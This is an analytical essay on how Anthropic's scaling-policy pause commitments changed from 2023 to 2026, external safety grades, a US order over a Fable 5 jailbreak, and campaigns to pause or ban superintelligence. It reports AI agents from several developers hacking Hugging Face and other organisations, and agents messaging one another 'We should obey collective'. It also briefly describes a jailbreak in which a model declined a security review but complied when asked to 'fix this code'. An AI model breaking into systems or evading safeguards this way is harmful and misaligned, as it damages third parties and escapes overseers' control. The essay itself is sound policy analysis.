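Anthropic promised to pause training, delay release or both if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's interest in such policies.

Anthropic knew that it might be unable to meet the higher levels. It wrote that they could require research breakthroughs, because developers generally had no way to prove that a model was safe. Yet it allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and not for ordinary competition. In a footnote, it said that danger from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

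Three versions of the policy show how far these promises moved.

| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | If rivals have weaker safeguards | Security against states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | No exception outside an extreme emergency | At ASL-3, theft must cost a state significant expense |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Use equivalent interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete it | Anthropic might lower its own | ASL-3 doesn't cover states that specifically target Anthropic, and ASL-4 would |
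| 3.4 (July 2026) | Promise to delay in two situations only | No promise to delay unless Anthropic has a clear lead | Recommended for the whole industry, with no promise to achieve it alone |

Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it gave reasons for the changes. It made some of them shortly before the old wording would have applied. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 capabilities and tests for them before training an ASL-3 model. It dropped the general form of that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities don't develop in distinct levels. By then it had described some capabilities that would require ASL-4 safeguards, but not the safeguards themselves.

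In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by employees with access to its models' weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.) Anthropic's explanation, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may be right, but the company still made its standard easier to meet just as the standard came into force.

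### A target within reach and one beyond it

The ASL-3 rules on misuse are the best example of the policy improving practice. They required Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) by users seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. To do this, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), researchers built classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Other staff had to run them cheaply on every product, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get partner companies to use them too.

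Holden Karnofsky, who advised on this work and later led the 2026 revision, believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something very much like the policy. Busy people in different departments cooperated because they knew the company had publicly committed to the goal. But he isn't sure the result justified all the effort, and he is judging a project he helped run.

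In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights. The fifth is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hacking organisations. RAND's measures for reaching it include completely isolated networks for working with the weights, and hardware that would let people use a model without being able to copy it. RAND calls this level "currently not possible" and says that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

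Anthropic's staff understood its unfinished ASL-4 and ASL-5 standards to require protection from state-backed thieves, though the company never formally promised to reach RAND's fifth security level. Its leaders thought their models might well need such protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

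According to Karnofsky, the harder target produced less urgency than the easier one. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. The work on ASL-3 security focused on stopping thieves from copying the model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the network. He worries that even this work led Anthropic to neglect many duller repairs that would have protected it against other attacks.

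The threat of a pause also put pressure on the testing meant to trigger it. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to stop work while its rivals continued. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

Suppose, for illustration, that failing to identify a dangerous model would cost a company $20 billion, and that declaring a model dangerous would cost it $15 billion in lost business. A company that considered only those costs would declare a model dangerous if it thought the chance of danger exceeded 75%. If the declaration instead cost $1 billion in extra safeguards, the threshold would fall to 5%. A severe penalty for admitting danger can therefore make a company slower to admit it, especially when the evidence is unclear.

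Evidence about how much risk a model posed was often unclear. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results didn't show that the risk was high, and an extensive laboratory trial hadn't settled the question. Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and rivals to act when a model crossed a threshold, but the ambiguous evidence persuaded few people.

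Karnofsky concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He says he would run a faster 5K by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record. Two goals at one company can't establish a general rule. They also differed in more than difficulty. Anthropic had defined its ASL-3 rules in detail but had hardly defined ASL-4, so some of the confusion Karnofsky describes might have come from vagueness rather than from the difficulty of the standard.

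### Splitting the standard in two

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the required safeguards achievable "with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) said that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It could have defined ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do.

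Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. It recommends that the industry go further, with security roughly at RAND's fourth level, which is meant to stop ordinary operations by leading state hackers.

The gap is wider for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development and better tests of its safeguards. But it recommends that developers across the industry show that neither a team backed by a leading state nor their own chief executive could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe.

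Anthropic argues that the total danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, it argues, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an early draft and gave TIME a bleaker explanation. He said Anthropic was shifting into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models (Slashdot, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

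Two of Anthropic's promises to delay remain, both for models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic would consider that threshold crossed if, for example, it saw or expected AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. If Anthropic has a clear lead but can't yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay such a model. It will also delay if every competitor with a similar model has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. A company can also hold back a model without having promised to, as Anthropic did later in 2026.

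The two-part policy resembles American drinking-water law, which sets a goal and a separate limit. But Anthropic writes both parts itself, and nobody can require it to narrow the gap between them. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. Outsiders have to review the report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that crosses the automation threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from it that readers can't judge its conclusions. The second is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

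### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly but argues that people had relied on its commitments when deciding whether to support the company. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When one critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger quoted the commitment to pause and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

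Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to follow the old policy regardless of the result. Habryka called it unworkable and agreed that the company should drop it, but thought that people who break promises should answer for it. The AI researcher known as davidad defended Anthropic more strongly, arguing that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as a step towards an international agreement, but that such an agreement was no longer plausible.

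Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that METR's original proposal for such policies allowed a company to continue if others rushed ahead. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that the policy was a binding promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so directly in the policy.

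The published versions of Anthropic's policy support each side for a different period. In 2023 Anthropic explicitly refused to use other companies' models as an excuse. Starting with the second version, in October 2024, it said in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Although few people base decisions on a footnote, anyone who relied on the first version has a stronger complaint than someone who read the second carefully.

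Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI were at first unhappy about the change but came to see it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they compare three options for the company: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise and using the exception when the time came, or dropping the promise openly. They prefer the third, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. But they think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

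Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. This fits the prediction, but the four companies face the same competition, so the others might have weakened or dropped theirs even if Anthropic had kept its promise.

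### What regulators and rivals copied

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, and by early 2026, 12 companies had one. California, New York and the European Union then began requiring large developers to publish such plans. These frameworks and laws are the strongest evidence that Anthropic's policy affected anyone else, although the evidence for how much it influenced the laws comes mainly from Anthropic itself.

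These governments adopted the attainable part by requiring companies to have a plan, but Karnofsky knows of no law close to passing that would require ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, legislators are much more willing to require something companies already do. That favours his approach of getting companies to adopt many affordable protections that laws can later make compulsory.

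Legal enforcement can also encourage companies to promise less. If auditors hold developers to their own frameworks, as in Illinois, a company that promises perfect security will fail its audit. Anthropic has put its legal obligations in a separate compliance document and can leave its more ambitious recommendations out of it. To avoid rewarding companies that promise less, a law would need to set minimum requirements that developers don't write themselves.

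Anthropic has also started to compare its safeguards with those of its rivals. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. This can improve practice only if some company adopts a better safeguard first.

### Model specifications

A model specification sets a standard for the model as well as the company. Developers can train a model towards a written description of good behaviour, but they can't guarantee it will follow the description every time. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec acknowledged that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, admitted that the company's training methods are imperfect and that Claude will probably not match the document's description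 in every respect.

Both companies release their models anyway. A developer whose model misses part of its specification can correct the next model without stopping its business, so it has less reason to weaken the specification than Anthropic had to weaken its promise to pause. But it is also under less pressure to make its models meet the specification.

The Responsible Scaling Policy contains some achievable steps towards Anthropic's ideal. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of introducing systematic measures to ensure that Claude follows the constitution. By July it planned to search records of its AI development for training methods or data that conflict with the constitution, and to regularly assess how Claude tends to behave. Anthropic can complete this work even if Claude still sometimes disobeys the constitution.

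A single compliance rate would be hard to interpret. A model might follow its specification in 99.9% of ordinary conversations but only 80% of conversations designed to confuse it, and its developer could truthfully publish either number. Even a 99.9% rate would mean a million failures in a billion conversations, most of them probably trivial and a few perhaps serious. For a specification to serve as a standard, someone other than the developer would have to choose the test conversations and decide which failures matter most.

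Anthropic's constitution also says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to whether AI systems matter morally. Anthropic describes its approach as a bet that taking part in AI development is better than staying out. A supporter of strict regulation can quote the comparison with a wiser civilisation as an admission that the industry should move more carefully. But the passage gives no way to measure caution, so nobody can use it to check whether Anthropic is getting closer to that ideal.

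### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is not controlled by the companies it covers. A panel of reviewers grades them from A+ to F on six subjects. These are the overall grades from the last two editions and the latest grades for two of the subjects (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
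|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F |

Every company scored at least as well on information sharing as on existential safety, which concerns the most extreme risks from future AI. Any company can publish documents now, but nobody knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligence. Every company got a low grade on this unsolved problem, which shows how far the industry is from the ideal. But six companies got an F for existential safety, and a small improvement by one of them wouldn't change its grade, so that part of the index gives them little reason to make small improvements.

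*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst grades in the December edition. Meta's grade rose slightly and the other two fell to an F, which suggests that public embarrassment does not reliably make companies improve.

Over a longer period the leading companies did improve. In the first index, in 2024, Anthropic received a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. But new laws on publishing safety plans arrived in the same period, and a change of reviewers or questions can also affect a grade. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with the best risk assessment for its wider range of tests and its work with outside testers. OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons to do that testing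 even if no one graded it.

The grades are also a poor measure of how much harm a particular model causes. They combine technical work with governance and transparency, so a company could raise its grade by publishing more while its models became more dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns against treating the grades as certification of how safely models perform in use.

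### The order to fix Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic fix a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, a powerful model the company had released publicly only days before. The White House used export controls to cut off access to the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, which he considered easy to resolve (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, 2026). He denied that the order was related to the administration's earlier disputes with the company. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had reportedly told the government about the jailbreak.

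Critics called the demand impossible to meet. Anthropic showed the White House's report to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who said the company wasn't paying her. She told The Atlantic, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that testers had given Fable 5 deliberately insecure code. The model refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code", and the testers then took some further steps by hand. Moussouris said the model was working as intended.

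A model can't repair a security flaw without identifying it, and an attacker can learn from the repair. Anthropic could easily have blocked that particular request, if that was all the administration wanted, but blocking every request like it would have stopped programmers from using Fable 5 to protect their own systems. If the administration wanted a model that repairs code without ever helping an attacker, it was asking for something no company can provide.

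Even *The Once and Future Fable 3*, which strongly criticizes the order, accepts that the White House needs the power to take such a model offline when it has good reason. The dispute was over whether this jailbreak was a good reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reported that many weaker models, including some from its competitors, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, removing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could have used the other models.

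The administration soon lifted the controls, and Anthropic made the model available again. The company still maintained that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to its most powerful models. Since no developer can prove that a model is immune to jailbreaks, the government must have accepted less than proof of immunity. Unlike Anthropic's promise to pause, the order had immediate force, but it lacked a public test for when the company had done enough. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry include a test more realistic than proof of immunity, which is that jailbreaks should be difficult to use reliably and for long.

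## Campaigns to pause AI or ban superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter set no conditions for the pause, unlike Anthropic's first promise to pause, which came six months later and applied only under certain conditions.

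The companies kept training, and Musk now runs a frontier developer, xAI. The letter may have influenced Anthropic's conditional promise that September, but the timing is weak evidence of that.

### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

Campaigners demanded more in October 2025, when the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined other technology leaders in calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. These terms allowed the prohibition to end, but the statement did not specify who would decide when scientists had agreed.

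Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026, quotes both the letter and the statement in its findings. It also quotes company leaders. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same.

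These findings are the clearest sign that the letter and the statement had an effect in Congress. But they support another far-reaching bill rather than a moderate one, and Sanders may have collected the quotations after deciding what to propose.

The moratorium bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. It covers any site used to develop or run AI at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that, among other things, require the government to approve AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and protect local people from higher electricity bills. One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium.

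A moratorium like this would give its sponsors leverage only if Congress passed it. Each month without new AI laws would then cost the industry money and give it a reason to want a deal, much as the 1992 pesticide ruling did for farmers and manufacturers.

Sanders's second bill was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. He and Casar announced it on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

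Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between the summary they released first and the bill they introduced. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have included products already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The bill covers AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

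The Act's temporary pause applies to a different group of systems, those trained with 10^25 or more operations. A data center with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach this threshold in less than 12 days, so the pause would affect every large developer. A fixed threshold also becomes easier to stay under as training becomes more efficient. At the lowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, a threefold gain in efficiency each year, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need about 10^24 in two years. A company could then train it legally during the pause, unless the government lowered the threshold.

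Stan reports that the pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would depend on people who might not share the sponsors' aims. A president who opposed the pause could staff the department quickly and have it write weak rules. Senators who supported the pause could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

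After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The bill would also ban systems with what it calls precursor characteristics of superintelligence. According to Roll Call, these include the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

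The clause on deception could be the hardest to obey. Its standard is technically unattainable because no developer can show that a model will never deceive anyone. Depending on how the department read the clause, it could rule out models that people use now. The bill also lacks the political support to pass.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders's office compared the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the office called the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

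The demands differ in what would stop, when it would resume and who would check. Anthropic's delay of its next model, announced in November, is included for comparison.

| Proposal or decision | What stops | When it resumes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | Not specified |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
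| Data center moratorium bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading of AI data centers | After Congress passes the listed laws | The energy secretary, with powers to inspect |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time advanced AI | Never for superintelligence, and after new rules for advanced AI | A new federal department |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | The first stage of training for its next model | January 2027 at the earliest | Anthropic |

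### A summer of incidents

Crediting the ban with what followed requires separating its effects from those of a run of alarming news. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives dates for most of the incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | More than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies warn that development could outrun human control |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its AI broke into Hugging Face |
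| July 30 | Anthropic says its models hacked three organisations |
| August 5 | Meta's Muse model hacks another company |
| By August 18 | OpenAI describes a two-week pause in training |
| By September 2 | Anthropic reveals that it paused some training for several weeks |
| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce the ban, and OpenAI releases Astra |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
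| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slower pace |
| September 18 | Google reports that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar introduce the ban |
| September 28 | OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raise safety concerns |

Two leading companies had already paused some of their training before Sanders announced anything about superintelligence, so the ban cannot have caused those pauses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reported that OpenAI's pause followed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Both pauses were short and each company chose its own terms, but no leading developer had come closer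 to doing what the 2023 signatories wanted.

The pauses are also hard to reconcile with Sanders's announcement. His office quoted earlier promises by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to stop development if it became too dangerous, and said that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honour them. Nolan's article about Anthropic's pause had appeared the day before. Sanders could answer that a pause of a few weeks was not meaningful, since both companies then resumed training more powerful models.

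In a letter to the companies, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called their conduct a betrayal of their own commitments. The letter quoted a 2023 promise that Anthropic had already replaced, so critics can evidently still judge a company by a standard it has abandoned.

Sanders based his argument on the incidents. His announcement included messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, among them "We should obey collective", and cited the scientists' July warning, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). He already wanted to restrict AI in March, when he sought a moratorium on data centers, but the summer's events may explain why he turned to superintelligence.

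The dates in the table are when incidents were disclosed, which can be long after they happened. Google's intrusions happened in May, but the company revealed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Political attention may therefore have affected when the public learned of some incidents, so it is harder to treat the incidents as a wholly separate cause.

Coxon, an AI researcher, left Anthropic five days after the ban was announced and was among several insiders who said that uncontrolled AI could wipe out humanity in the near future. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says he thinks Coxon's resignation took safety concerns into the mainstream, but this is a commentator's impression and isn't based on a measurement. The resignation came too late to have prompted the bill, though it may have changed how people received it. Amodei published his essay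 four days after the resignation.

### Amodei changes his mind

Earlier in 2026, Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he wrote that AI companies must slow down. He is one of the few people involved who have explained in detail why they changed their position.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons, both concerns that Amodei said had grown over the previous few months. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

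He argued that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter had made little sense, because models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A defender of the letter could reply that governments might have used the earlier pause to set up the inspections and agreements whose absence now makes a pause so difficult.

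Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

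He used the contrast with a pause when he made that distinction, whether or not he meant to. But the pause he discussed was from 2023, and he could have made the same comparison if Sanders had never proposed a ban.

His rivals responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed to be paced and said his company would also admit independent evaluators. He added that pacing had been a major subject at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", then said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also expressed support.

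President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto reports that China was also hostile. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. So the two governments whose agreement Amodei most needed both refused a plan much milder than the Sanders ban. China's objection was about American power, and there is no sign that the ban, which two American progressives proposed, influenced it.

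Ten days after Amodei's essay, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams reported. He also ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. Trump already held this position before anyone made the radical demands, so his remarks don't show that the demands hardened his stance, though critics of such demands might see the remarks as backlash.

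There are reasons to doubt Amodei's own account. A chief executive would rather say that evidence persuaded him than that he was responding to a senator whose bill could put people in his industry in prison. Amodei also had a commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that competition produces the worst outcomes and therefore concludes that companies should not be allowed to police themselves.

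The events of August still fit Amodei's account better than a sudden conversion after September 3. Anthropic had already paused some training, and Altman's remark suggests that OpenAI was discussing the pace of development at about the same time. In mid-August, David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Opponents were already treating moderate regulation as excessive, even though no extreme proposal, such as a ban, was on offer for them to link it to.

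### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He then listed what a law should contain:

- mandatory assessments of risk
- outside testing and audits
- evaluators working inside each company
- speed limits on AI that builds better AI
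- measures to pace the frontier as a whole

*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Amodei's proposal would let regulators block a model's release, and even its training or its use inside a company, if the risk was unacceptable. That power overlaps with a central part of the Sanders and Casar bill, which would require federal approval to deploy advanced AI. Amodei rejects the permanent ban and the immediate pause, but by November he wanted the government to be able to veto individual models. The ban could have helped to produce his proposal even if the proposal cannot pass.

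Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and said it had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was holding itself to a higher standard. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

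Anthropic's six-week delay in training is less than a quarter of the pause that the 2023 signatories wanted. They also wanted every laboratory to take part and outsiders to be able to verify the pause. Anthropic acted alone, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Tech Trenches also found the delay in the document Anthropic filed for its share sale on October 26, which said that the company had recently decided to put off training by more than a month to protect its models from theft. The filing disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk, a month before the public heard about it as a safety measure. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is probably real, since a false statement in such a filing has legal consequences.

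Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. It wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. Anthropic thus recommends a stricter rule than the one it follows, as it does in the two lists in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

These measures could reduce risk directly, which few of the campaigns could do. Anthropic is building highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which addresses the danger of theft. But the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so the delay affected only a model that didn't exist yet. Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. That was longer than the delay in November, and it began before Sanders had introduced either bill.

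The commitment to admit evaluators has shrunk in practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it excellent but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump and several companies signed in late September, also encouraged companies to admit evaluators. Trump had refused to slow AI down earlier that month, but he was evidently willing to accept one of the milder parts of Amodei's plan.

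### Opinion and the politicians who follow it

Most Americans were already open to the campaigns' aims. Even the safety experts who told Elmore that a pause was nearly impossible conceded that the public liked the idea.

The best-known poll results from 2026 are about whether AI is developing too fast and whether the government has done too little, not about support for a pause, so they can't show whether that support has grown since 2023. Measuring the change would require asking similar samples the same question in both years.

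A poll's wording also affects how much support it finds, because some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads to them. Suppose 65% of one group agree that companies should pause AI development, while 45% of a second group agree that companies should continue it. If the other 55% of the second group want a pause, support is 65% by one wording and 55% by the other. The average, 60%, is a better estimate than either. A poll that uses only one wording can still show a trend if the wording stays the same each time.

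The change among politicians is easier to see. The Los Angeles Times reported that possible 2028 presidential candidates hurried to publish AI plans in the weeks before Sanders introduced the ban. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his the day before, and on the day of the introduction Representative Ro Khanna urged Trump to seek an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. These proposals are more moderate than the ban and appeared after its first announcement, as supporters of the contrast theory would expect. But they also appeared after two months of news about escaped agents and just before an election.

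Steinhauser's record is a useful check because he stated his position both before and after the announcement. On September 2, the day before the announcement, he published an article calling for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping to end what he called reckless competition. Three weeks later, he praised the sponsors of the ban but declined to support it. He may have sounded more moderate by then, but he had already wanted something ambitious before the announcement, and neither statement suggests that the ban changed his position.

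### The case for asking openly

Sanders defended the scale of his demand when he introduced the bill, saying that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas ...". He told reporters that he would rather people called him an alarmist than a father or grandfather asleep at the wheel. If he is right about the danger, asking only for audits would understate it and give voters good reason to think audits were enough.

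Elmore argues that the experts who dismissed a pause assumed the politics of the moment would not change, when they could have helped to change them by saying what they wanted. This is Overton's original theory of open persuasion, which doesn't require anyone to pretend about what they want.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant country and company joined it, because a pause can be infeasible without being undesirable. His complaint shows what can go wrong when people don't ask for what they want. Suppose three companies would each stop if the other two did. If each says only that it won't stop alone, an outsider will count three opponents of a pause that all three would accept. A public demand for a pause gives companies a reason to state their conditions. Hassabis had already stated his by the time Sanders quoted him in March, and Mowshowitz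 suspects that Amodei would oppose a full pause on any terms.

Some employees of AI companies also signed the call for a ban. In statements quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, argued against gambling on a technology that might turn out either wonderfully or disastrously. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, said the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Such endorsements make it harder to dismiss the ban as the work of people who don't understand the technology. But a few signatures don't show what most employees think, and more than 1,000 scientists at these companies had already signed a milder warning in July.

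However, radical groups could discredit moderate ones by association. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat of violence from a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a group that had blockaded the company's doors. Stop AI said it remained committed to nonviolence. Moderate groups had nothing to do with the threat, but opponents of AI regulation would have an obvious reason to mention it whenever someone called AI an emergency.

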